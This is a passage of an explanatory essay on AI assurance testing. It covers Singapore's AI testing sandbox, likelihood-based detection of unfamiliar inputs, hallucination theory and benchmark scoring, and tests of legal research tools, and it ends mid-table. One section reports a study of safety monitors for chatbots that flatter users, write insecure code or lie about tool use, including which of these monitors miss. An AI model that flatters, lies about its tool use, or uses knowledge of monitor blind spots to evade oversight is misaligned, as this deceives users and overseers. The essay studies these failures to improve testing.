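IMDA and the Foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. According to the OECD's entry on the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), each test lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report, but does not bring regulatory approval. AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) reports that the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. The total probably includes the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13. That group included a legal research tool and a second application from Changi General Hospital, a chatbot that junior doctors can ask about clinical guidelines.

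IMDA also drew on this experience in its Starter Kit for testing applications based on language models, published in January 2026. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed international standard on benchmarking and red-teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-8, that builds on the Starter Kit and the Sandbox.

On 14 October 2026 IMDA added a kit for AI agents. Only three of the 17 applications in the pilot had used a language model to direct an agent's work. According to CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*, testers using the kit are meant to examine the tools an agent used, the information it accessed and the decisions it made, as well as the result. This extends SoftServe's approach at the hospital, where a correct recommendation could hide a factual error.

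The Foundation launched an accreditation programme for testing firms on the same day. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) names the first five as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five were also testers in the 2025 pilot, where participants had asked for such a scheme. Accreditation lasts one year and covers specific kinds of testing.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out the accreditation criteria, including technical competence, finances and operational readiness. Assessors check the services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as the Starter Kit, which draws on the pilot. Accreditation can therefore show that a firm follows the emerging practice, but it is not independent evidence that the practice finds the faults that matter. The Foundation also says an accredited firm's assessment doesn't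 cover changes made after the test, differences in deployment or risks from integration with other companies' systems.

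## Likelihood as a warning of unfamiliar inputs

If a hospital limits its claim about a summariser to English reports of adult chest scans, a clean test record is little evidence of how it will handle a child's scan, a report in Malay or the output of a new scanner. The summariser will still receive such inputs, so the hospital needs a warning when it does. Researchers call these out-of-distribution inputs, meaning they are unlike the data used to train or test the model.

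A short program can catch some differences, such as the patient's age or the language of the input. The alarm is most valuable for differences that nobody thought to list, and generative models seemed to provide one with little extra work. A model that has learned p(x) should assign high values, called likelihoods, to inputs like its training data and low values to everything else. An engineer could compute the likelihood of each new input and send those with low values to a person. Christopher Bishop, a specialist in neural networks, proposed this in 1994. The method is attractive because it needs no labels and no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

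### The 2018 finding

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on small images with three kinds of generative model. Glow turns an image into noise through reversible steps, so it can calculate the image's likelihood exactly. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the image into a short code and can only approximate its likelihood. PixelCNN predicts an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts tokens.

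The researchers trained the models on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of frogs, horses, ships, trucks and similar things. They then computed likelihoods for SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. People can easily tell the two collections apart, but all three models gave the house numbers higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 images.

Glow's results are in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits per colour value that a compression program based on the model would need. A lower number means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 pixels with three values each), so the average gap is about 3,300 bits per image. An alarm for low likelihood would have flagged the photographs instead of the house numbers.

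Glow also assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to the pictures of clothing on which it was trained, and did the same for house numbers when trained on celebrity faces. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. But when Glow was trained on house numbers, it assigned lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs, as Bishop's proposal requires. An engineer who tested only this case would have wrongly concluded that low likelihood was a dependable warning of unfamiliar inputs.

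### Why the wrong images score higher

The failure doesn't require a badly trained model. Take a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, under which the values of an input are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-likelihood of an input x is:

log p(x) = −(3,072/2) · log 2π − ½ (x₁² + x₂² + … + x₃₀₇₂²)

The first term is the same for every input, so only the sum of squares matters. For values with mean 0, the average square equals the variance. The second term therefore subtracts an average of 3,072/2 = 1,536 for familiar data of variance 1, which this model describes perfectly, but only 768 for unfamiliar data of variance 0.5. The unfamiliar data score 768 nats higher (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm), which makes their likelihood about 10³³³ times as high. The scores of the familiar data have a standard deviation of only about 39 nats, so practically every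 unfamiliar input scores higher than every familiar one.

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in the images. Pictures of house numbers have roughly the same average colour values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. For a simplified version of Glow, they derived an approximation that predicts such data will receive higher likelihoods whatever the model's parameters. When they reduced the variance of both sets by moving the pixels towards grey, the likelihoods rose.

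Data can have a higher likelihood than the model's own samples and yet almost never appear among them, because likelihood here is a density. The chance of a sample landing in a region also depends on the region's size. In the example, density is highest at the centre, where every value is 0, but there is far more volume further out, so nearly all samples lie in a thin shell at a distance of about √3,072, or 55, from the centre. The data of variance 0.5 lie at about 39, where the density is higher but samples almost never fall.

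This shell is the distribution's typical set. In general, the typical set contains the inputs for which −log p(x) is close to its average value, the entropy H:

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

Here ε is a small margin. In the simpler case of a biased coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600 heads.

### Three repairs

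Given the typical set, an obvious fix is to flag inputs with unusually high likelihood as well as those with low likelihood. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) averaged −log p(x) over a batch of inputs and compared the result with the average for the training data. They set the threshold for the difference by resampling familiar images held out of training.

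With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, but only about 1% of familiar batches. It did much worse on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with different categories, flagging only about 20% of batches even with 150 images per batch. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of the faces and of CIFAR photographs overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could separate them. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) generalised the typicality test and argued that the earlier failures did not necessarily show that the models were miscalibrated.

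The test needs batches of inputs, which limits how a deployer can use it. A hospital might notice that a whole day's reports from a new scanner look wrong, but a single unusual patient's report could easily go undetected.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blamed the background. Much of an image's likelihood comes from pixels that have nothing to do with its subject, such as the black area around a handwritten digit. They trained a second model on randomly corrupted copies of the training data, which preserve the background statistics but destroy most of the subject. Their score is the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods:

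log p(x) − log p_background(x)

If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, found that images that compress well, such as blocks of a single colour, had high likelihoods almost regardless of subject. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed size was stronger than −0.9, so file size would have worked nearly as well as the neural network for flagging unfamiliar images. They subtracted the compressed size L(x) from the model's −log₂ p(x), both in bits per dimension. A high result means that a general-purpose compression program needs fewer bits to encode the image than the model does.

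Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a score near 0 means the detector ranks the two kinds of input backwards. The table gives some results from both teams. Its Fashion-MNIST rows, where the familiar images show clothing, come from *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022), which compared earlier repairs with a new one.

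| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood alone | Repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.095 | Background ratio | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.083 | Complexity | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.526 | Complexity | 0.535 |
| Known bacteria | Newly discovered bacteria | 0.626 | Background ratio | 0.755 |
| Fashion-MNIST | House numbers | 0.998 | Background ratio | 0.546 |
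| Fashion-MNIST | Random noise | 1.000 | Complexity | 0.490 |

Both repairs fixed the famous case, but on Fashion-MNIST they made almost perfect detectors little better than guessing. Although a team with a rival method has a reason to find such cases, *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) found similar instability in the background ratio. With one way of corrupting the training images, its AUROC on house numbers fell from 0.995 to 0.312 as the images went from very dark to very bright. A deployer doesn't know how the next unfamiliar input will differ, so a good average over many image sets gives little assurance that the detector will catch it.

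The results for CIFAR-100 and the bacteria matter more to an assurer than those for house numbers, because unfamiliar inputs in practice can closely resemble familiar ones. A child's chest scan is far more like an adult's than a house number is like a frog. Ren and colleagues modelled the bacterial test on a real diagnostic problem, in which a classifier meets DNA from species that nobody had identified when it was trained. They treated bacterial classes discovered before 2011 as familiar and tested on classes discovered after 2016. Even with the repair, a true positive rate of 80% came with a false positive rate of 47%, which would be a heavy burden for any laboratory that had to check the alarms by hand.

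### Why a perfect model would not be enough

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argued that better models would not make the repairs unnecessary, because density depends on how one represents the data.

Suppose the diameters of lung nodules are spread evenly between 2 and 10 millimetres. Every diameter then has the same probability density, so an alarm for low density would not flag any nodule over the others. Now suppose the hospital records the same nodules by volume, which grows with the cube of the diameter. The small nodules crowd together and the large ones spread out, so the density for a 2-millimetre nodule becomes 25 times the density for a 10-millimetre one. The alarm would now flag the largest nodules, although nothing about the patients has changed.

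The general rule for a reversible change of description from x to z is, in one dimension:

p(z) = p(x) / |dz/dx|

Le Lan and Dinh proved that, for continuous data under mild conditions, a reversible change in how inputs are represented can produce almost any ranking of them by density. A typicality test has the same weakness, because there is always a representation in which the density is the same everywhere and every input is therefore typical. An engineer with unlimited data and an exact p(x) would still need a reason to think that pixels, or any other representation, give anomalies low density.

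A ratio of two densities avoids this problem because the factor |dz/dx| cancels, but the engineer has to specify the second density, which means guessing what unfamiliar inputs look like. Plain likelihood also contains such a guess, since Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that likelihood is the best possible detector if unfamiliar data are uniformly distributed. They also trained a diffusion model on an image classifier's internal representations instead of on pixels, to test whether pixels had caused the earlier failures. But data that are uniform under one description need not be uniform under another, and a hospital has no reason to expect its unfamiliar reports to be uniform under either.

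The proof relies on changes of description that an engineer is unlikely to choose by accident, so it rules out a guarantee that likelihood alarms work but doesn't show that every one will fail. It also doesn't apply directly to text, which is made of discrete tokens, although Le Lan and Dinh point out that the choice of tokens or of language can have a similar effect. Even with these limits, the proof means that an assurer can't assume an alarm works just because the model fits the data well, so the alarm needs its own test.

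### Language models in 2025 and 2026

For text, researchers usually convert likelihood into perplexity, which averages over the N tokens and so doesn't penalise long texts merely for being long:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · log p(x))

Perplexity is higher when a model assigns lower probability to a text. For example, a model that gives every token a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar a statement is to a language model, because developers rarely release their training data. In OLMo, whose training text was available for comparison, perplexity was closely related to how often the statement's word sequences occurred in that text, so likelihood does carry information about familiarity.

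However, an assurer needs to compare inputs with the cases the system was tested on, not with the model's training text. A language model trained on thousands of paediatrics articles may assign a high likelihood to a child's scan report, even if the hospital never tested the model on one. To detect inputs outside the tested range, engineers have to fit the detector to data from that range.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, did something similar for conversations with chatbots. They tested whether a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe, would detect kinds of misbehaviour missing from its training data. Existing guard models have been trained on too much data for a fair test, so the researchers trained their own on a restricted set. They left out seven kinds of failure,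 including extreme flattery, insecure code and lies about tool use, and then tested the models on those.

They combined the guard model's score with two measures of unfamiliarity. One was perplexity under a language model that they had fine-tuned on safe conversations. The other was the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the numbers inside the network, or activations. If h is the list of activations for a new conversation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations for safe training conversations, the distance is:

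D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

This measures how far h is from the average, allowing for how much the activations normally vary and how they vary together. Ranking conversations by D is equivalent to ranking them by likelihood under a normal distribution fitted to the activations, so this method applies the older idea to the network's activations.

For the main comparison, the researchers set every threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of familiar, safe conversations. They also tested harmless conversations that they had translated into Swahili by machine:

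| Monitor | Unsafe conversations caught, average of seven sets | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The averages hide large differences. With both measures, the monitor caught 70% of jailbreaks, up from 46%, but still less than 1% of the insecure code. Feng and colleagues explain that perplexity works when many tokens are unusual, as in flattery. When the assistant lies about one failed tool call, the few unusual tokens have little effect on the average over the conversation. *AP-OOD* (2026) presents a detector that uses information from individual tokens and reports improvements for summarisation and translation, which are closer to the hospital's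 tasks.

Whether 98.4% is a bad result depends on what the alarm is for. Feng and colleagues were looking for misbehaviour, so a harmless conversation in Swahili was a false alarm. An assurer whose claim covers only English would want an alarm for every such conversation, and the monitor with perplexity missed 89% of them. A language-identification program would do this job with less computation, but the result is still a reason to prefer distances between activations for this purpose, though it comes from one language and a combined score.

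The same paper gives some indication of what developers use in practice. It describes guard models such as Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard as a dedicated layer of defence for language models. These models learn from labelled examples or reason in text about whether a conversation is safe, so they don't rely on likelihood or distance. Feng and colleagues argue that out-of-distribution detection should become a standard part of monitoring, which suggests that it isn't yet. However, the paper is a research team's account, not a survey of deployed products.

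A hospital could try the approach by fitting a distance measure to the reports on which it had tested its summariser. If the threshold were set to flag 1% of ordinary reports, a stream of 500 a day would produce about five needless checks, which seems manageable. The alarm could also support conformal prediction, a statistical method whose error guarantees depend on new cases resembling old ones. To find out what the alarm catches, the hospital would have to run it on reports on children's scans, reports from other scanners and any other unfamiliar inputs its staff could think of. Good results would be evidence about those kinds of input, but they would not establish a detection rate for kinds nobody had thought of.

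## The theory of hallucination and the testing of legal research tools

A detector for unfamiliar inputs does not prevent false answers to ordinary questions, and most deployers in Singapore's pilot worried about inaccurate output. Theorists have proved that certain language models must hallucinate at a predictable rate. Law is a good field for comparing that theory with products, because companies have sold legal research tools as nearly free of hallucination and anyone can look up the cases they cite.

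### Facts seen only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Their example is what a person had for lunch last Tuesday, and a birthday is another. They assumed conditions that make the model's task easier, in which the training documents are independent draws from one unchanging source, each contains at most one such fact, and none contains a falsehood.

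Suppose 10,000 training statements each give somebody's birthday, and 2,000 of them are about people who appear only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 9,999 don't mention that person. So about 20% of new statements from the same source should be about people missing from the training data. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

A model is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the facts that it generates with a given probability occur about as often in real text. A calibrated model can't just repeat the birthdays in its training data, because it would then produce those facts more often than they occur in real text. About a fifth of its statements must be about people who aren't in that data. The model has no way to tell which of 365 possible dates is right for each of them, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

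Let s be the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, N the number of statements, δ the model's miscalibration, F the number of true facts and H the number of plausible falsehoods. If unseen statements are all, on average, equally likely to be true, then for at least 99% of training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ s − δ − 300·F/H − 7/√N

For birthdays, F/H is 1/364 and the third term is 0.82, so the bound is below zero. The bound is informative only for facts with a far larger number of plausible falsehoods, such as who ate what, where and when.

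Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". With E as the number of wrong answers available for each question, their bound is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

This removes the difficulty with birthdays, since 2/364 is only about half a percentage point. But the next term is 0.90 when N is 10,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing for the example above, even though 20% is still a sensible estimate. If N is 100 million and s is still 20%, that term is 0.015, and a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm that would be wrong only about 20% of the time with that much data, so nobody can raise the bound much. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, also takes the 2023 result to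 mean that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is roughly the share of facts missing from its training data, and adds further lower bounds.

An assurer usually can't do this calculation for a commercial model, because developers seldom publish their training text. They also remove duplicates from that text, which changes how many facts appear only once.

### Generating and checking

Kalai and colleagues derive their bound from a more general result, which links the errors a model generates to the errors it would make in telling true statements from false ones. In the test they use, half the items are true statements from real text and half are falsehoods picked at random from the E possible ones. The model can be used as a classifier by accepting each statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E and rejecting the rest. The share of falsehoods accepted is a, and the share of true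 statements rejected is b.

1. The classifier accepts a·E falsehoods, and the model generates each with probability above 1/E. Together they make up at least a share a of the model's output.
2. Statements that the classifier rejects make up a share b of real text. By calibration they also make up at least b − δ of the model's output.
3. If there are V true statements in all, the rejected ones among them have a total probability of at most V/E, because each has at most 1/E. The rest of the rejected output, at least b − δ − V/E, is false.

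Adding the falsehoods from steps 1 and 3 gives an error rate of at least a + b − V/E − δ. The classifier's own error rate m is (a + b)/2, because each kind of item makes up half the test, so:

error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

If nothing distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, m is close to one half and nearly everything the model generates about them is wrong.

The result also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. DeepSeek-V3 was a poor model for this task, and a better model fixed the problem without any new facts.

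### Models that escape the bound

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which developers have trained to predict text and not yet adjusted further. Neither paper claims that every language model must hallucinate, despite the title of the 2023 paper. A program that looks up answers in a fixed table, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does a model that only repeats true sentences from its training data. Both can avoid errors because they are badly calibrated.

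Deployed chatbots have had that further training. OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, which both papers reproduce, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after. The term δ is no longer small, so the theorem may guarantee nothing about the product people use.

Kalai and Vempala also exempt two kinds of hallucination that matter a great deal in law. Published references usually appear many times in a large body of text, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. They also see no clear statistical reason for a model to contradict a document supplied by the application, because a program that could detect the contradiction could filter it out. A legal research tool with retrieval cites published cases from documents it has just fetched, so on this theory it should be one of the easier products to get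 right.

### Why guessing pays

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because of how benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers who want high scores will therefore end up with models that guess.

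Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Abstaining still scores zero. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected score is:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the threshold t. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, giving it scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. Under ordinary scoring, the same answer scores 0.6 points on average.

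Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, one abstains, while the other guesses and gets 6 right and 24 wrong. Ordinary scoring puts the guesser ahead by 76 to 70. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the guesser's score falls to 4 and the other model's stays at 70.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT once used them. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes to how researchers apply them. The first is to tell the model the threshold, so that one model can do best at every threshold by guessing when the penalty for a wrong answer is small and abstaining when it is large. The second is to include the penalties in the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on, because a separate hallucination test can't outweigh many others that reward guessing.

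There is little sign so far that the mainstream benchmarks have changed. Of the ten that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with a minor hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reported the same pattern two months later, but it names eight of the same nine benchmarks and so adds little independent evidence. Some new tests penalise errors. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, released one in November 2025 that subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for abstaining. But this is a separate test of knowledge, and Kalai and colleagues asked for changes to the existing benchmarks.

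### Invented cases in court

In June 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited at least six cases invented by ChatGPT. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The total rose from 1,455 on 17 May 2026 to 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A separate British list by the barrister Matthew Lee had 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

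The quarterly numbers fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin told Robert that this was largely because of better models and tools, but some of the fall may be due to delays in finding decisions. The database grew by 879 between May and November, but only about 700 decisions seem to date from those months, based on the quarterly figures. Charlotin is therefore probably still finding older decisions, and the numbers for recent quarters may grow too. Even with a decline, 2026 is well above 2025. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* gives 574 American cases for the first half of 2026, against 526 for all of 2025.

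These figures can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered. The count also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, and invented cases are the easiest to notice. Legal Reader reports an analysis of 3,609 errors in American cases, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. The last two probably make up a larger share of all errors, because finding them requires reading the opinion.

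The cases also provide little evidence about specialist legal products. Most come from people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, and these people are more likely to have used a general chatbot than an expensive research service.

### A test of three legal research products

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues from Stanford and Yale tested the specialist products directly. They took 40 legal questions word for word from existing collections and wrote or adapted another 162. They registered all 202 publicly before running the evaluation, to show that they had not kept only the questions the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar examination courses. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such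 as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

They put the questions to Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and to two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three use retrieval. Legal experts marked each answer by hand. An answer was a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. It was incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citing authority for its key claims. It was accurate only if it was correct and properly supported.

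The first three columns of figures below come from the study. The fourth shows hallucinations as a share of complete answers (those that were accurate or hallucinated). The last shows the score per 100 questions under Kalai and colleagues' rule, with a penalty of 3 and incomplete answers scored as zero.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers | Score with penalty of 3 |
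|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | +14 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | −57 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% | −31 |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same headline hallucination rate of 17%, but only because Ask Practical Law AI so often gave no answer or an unsupported one. Its complete answers were wrong nearly half the time. Westlaw's tool gave twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, yet it scores worse when each error loses 3 points. Only Lexis+ AI scores above zero, which is what a tool would get by declining every question. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody told the tools about the penalty.

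The team also ran GPT-4 without retrieval and found that it hallucinated more than any of the three legal products. This is weaker evidence for retrieval than it looks, because the team told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which is close to telling it to guess. The legal products ran with whatever instructions their makers gave them.

The percentages are also uncertain. With 202 questions, a rate of 17% has a margin of sampling error of about 5 percentage points either way. A fourth expert also independently marked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original label on 41. Disagreement on about 15% of answers is large compared with a hallucination rate of 17%, although some of the differences would cancel out in the totals.

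### Errors that the theory does not explain

Most of the products' mistakes did not involve inventing obscure facts. In four of the ten Westlaw examples that Magesh and colleagues print, the tool's answer was the opposite of what the court had decided. In another, the answer treated a defendant's announcement as the court's position. Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as valid and cited the decision that had struck it down.

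In such cases the tool had access to the opinion, so how often a fact appeared in the training text hardly matters. Court opinions describe losing arguments, overruled decisions and lower courts' errors at length, and a model has to work out which sentences state the law. Retrieval can also fetch the wrong document. When the team asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI returned a real case by another judge, probably because one of the parties was called Luther.

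Kalai and Vempala's argument that a program could filter out contradictions with a source assumes that somebody can build that program. This is easy for wrong dates, but a program that catches misread holdings would need much of a lawyer's skill. The more general inequality between classification and generation errors roughly fits misread holdings, since a model that can't distinguish a holding from a losing argument will sometimes write down the wrong one. But the inequality can't yet be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody has measured the classification error on legal questions.

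The argument about scoring applies better to legal research tools. Kalai and colleagues point out that it also holds for models with retrieval, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. The answer about Judge Wilgarten looks like such a guess.

### What the vendors disputed

Much of the dispute with the vendors is about what "hallucination" means. LexisNexis had advertised linked legal citations completely free of hallucinations, which could be true if it meant only that each link led to a real document. After the evaluation, the company said that its promise was "not perfection" but covered all linked citations. Magesh and colleagues reply that if a citation only has to link to a real document, a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question and never hallucinate. One Thomson Reuters executive also seemed to use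 the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another used it for any plausible but completely false response.

An assurance case needs the broader definition, because a client can lose through a misread case as easily as through an invented one. Thomson Reuters (2026) now appears to accept much of this. In an August 2026 article on evaluating legal AI, the company says that invented cases are relatively easy to catch and that misattribution is potentially more dangerous, as Magesh and colleagues had argued against the narrow definition two years earlier. It also argues that a benchmark which only checks whether an answer mentions the right legal standard will not distinguish answers that apply the standard from those that only name it.

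Access was also a problem because Thomson Reuters refused the team's first three requests to test Westlaw's tool and granted access only after the first results came out. The vendors could fairly object that the products have changed since. LexisNexis released a second generation of Lexis+ AI after the team had finished testing in April 2024, and the results don't cover it. Yet UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still states in the present tense that legal tools with retrieval hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, citing the study's 2025 journal version. Readers could easily mistake this for a measurement of current products, but the tools' answers date from spring 2024.

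### Later tests

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, published a comparison of legal research tools in October 2025. According to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), four products, including ChatGPT, scored within four points of one another and above a baseline set by lawyers. The specialist products did slightly better overall than ChatGPT. This suggests progress since 2024, though the scores don't measure the same thing as Magesh and colleagues' hallucination rates.

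Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis chose not to take part in the comparison, and a third large vendor, vLex, withdrew before publication. The comparison therefore has no later figure for any of the products in the 2024 study. When vendors can choose whether to be included, the published results will probably favour products whose makers expected to do well.

In 2026 the Singapore Academy of Law had its research tool, LawNet AI, tested through the country's assurance Sandbox. Resaro, which had also tested the anti-money-laundering assistant in the pilot, did the testing. LawNet AI answers legal research questions from Singapore cases and legislation, and GovInsider's *Singapore trials agentic AI for corporate compliance* reports that it covered contract law at launch. It takes one question at a time and doesn't allow follow-up questions.

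Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* lists three risks. The first is an answer that is wrong, unsupported or missing an important qualification. The second is disclosure of the application's confidential instructions. The third is inconsistency when a user repeats a question or changes its wording but not its meaning, for instance through typing errors, synonyms or a different tone. Resaro generated test questions with a program and combined an LLM judge with human expert review.

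Resaro found that general-purpose methods for generating test data did not work well for law, where a newer case may have superseded an older one and a small change in how a question is framed can change the right answer. A question without enough context has no single right answer, so its score means little. Resaro also concluded that testers had to assess correctness together with faithfulness to the source, citations and completeness. Magesh and colleagues had worked out a similar scheme for American law. Resaro's summary gives lessons but no error rate for LawNet AI, so other deployers can borrow only the testing approach.

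### A law firm's own test

How often a product will mislead a firm's lawyers depends on the product's current version, its documents and the questions the lawyers ask, so the firm can't get that rate from the theorem or the published tests. The theorem is still good reason to distrust a promise of zero errors from a model that always answers, and the published tests show which mistakes to look for.

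The firm could draw 200 past questions at random from its own research records, run them through the tool and have lawyers mark the answers using Magesh and colleagues' definitions. As long as error rates are in the tens of per cent, 200 questions are enough to estimate a product's rate roughly. Testing a claim of fewer than 1 error in 1,000 would take far more questions.

Kalai and colleagues intended the scoring rule for benchmark designers, but it is arguably more useful to such a firm. They would ideally have set the penalty according to the real-world harm that errors cause, but considered this impractical because the harm differs between applications and users. A single firm needs to estimate only the harm that errors cause in its own work. If its partners think one misleading answer does as much harm as nine good answers do good, the penalty is 9 and the threshold is 0.9. With that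 penalty, the 2024 version of Lexis+ AI would score 65 − 9 × 17 = −88 per 100 questions.

That calculation assumes that errors reach the client. If lawyers read every cited case, most errors do no harm beyond the time lawyers spend catching them. The length of the answers then matters, because each extra claim is another thing to check. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words in the 2024 test, against 219 for Lexis+ AI. The firm would therefore have to record checking time and missed errors as well as the tool's mistakes.

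## Medical chatbots that know the answer but do not help the user

Unlike lawyers, who know what to ask a research tool and can read the cases it cites, people who ask a chatbot about a headache often don't know which details matter or how to tell good advice from bad. The model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what they will do next. Researchers can find out by running a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to use the tool or manage without it. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) define a tool's utility as how much using it changes a person's ability to reach a goal. The group without the tool provides the baseline for measuring that change.

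### The Oxford trial

In February 2026 Bean and colleagues, an Oxford-led team, published a trial of this kind in Nature Medicine. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The team asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what was wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or treating themselves at home. According to The New Indian Express' *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds*, the team randomly assigned the chatbot users to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly Google.

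The team also gave the scenarios to the models directly. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the results:

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
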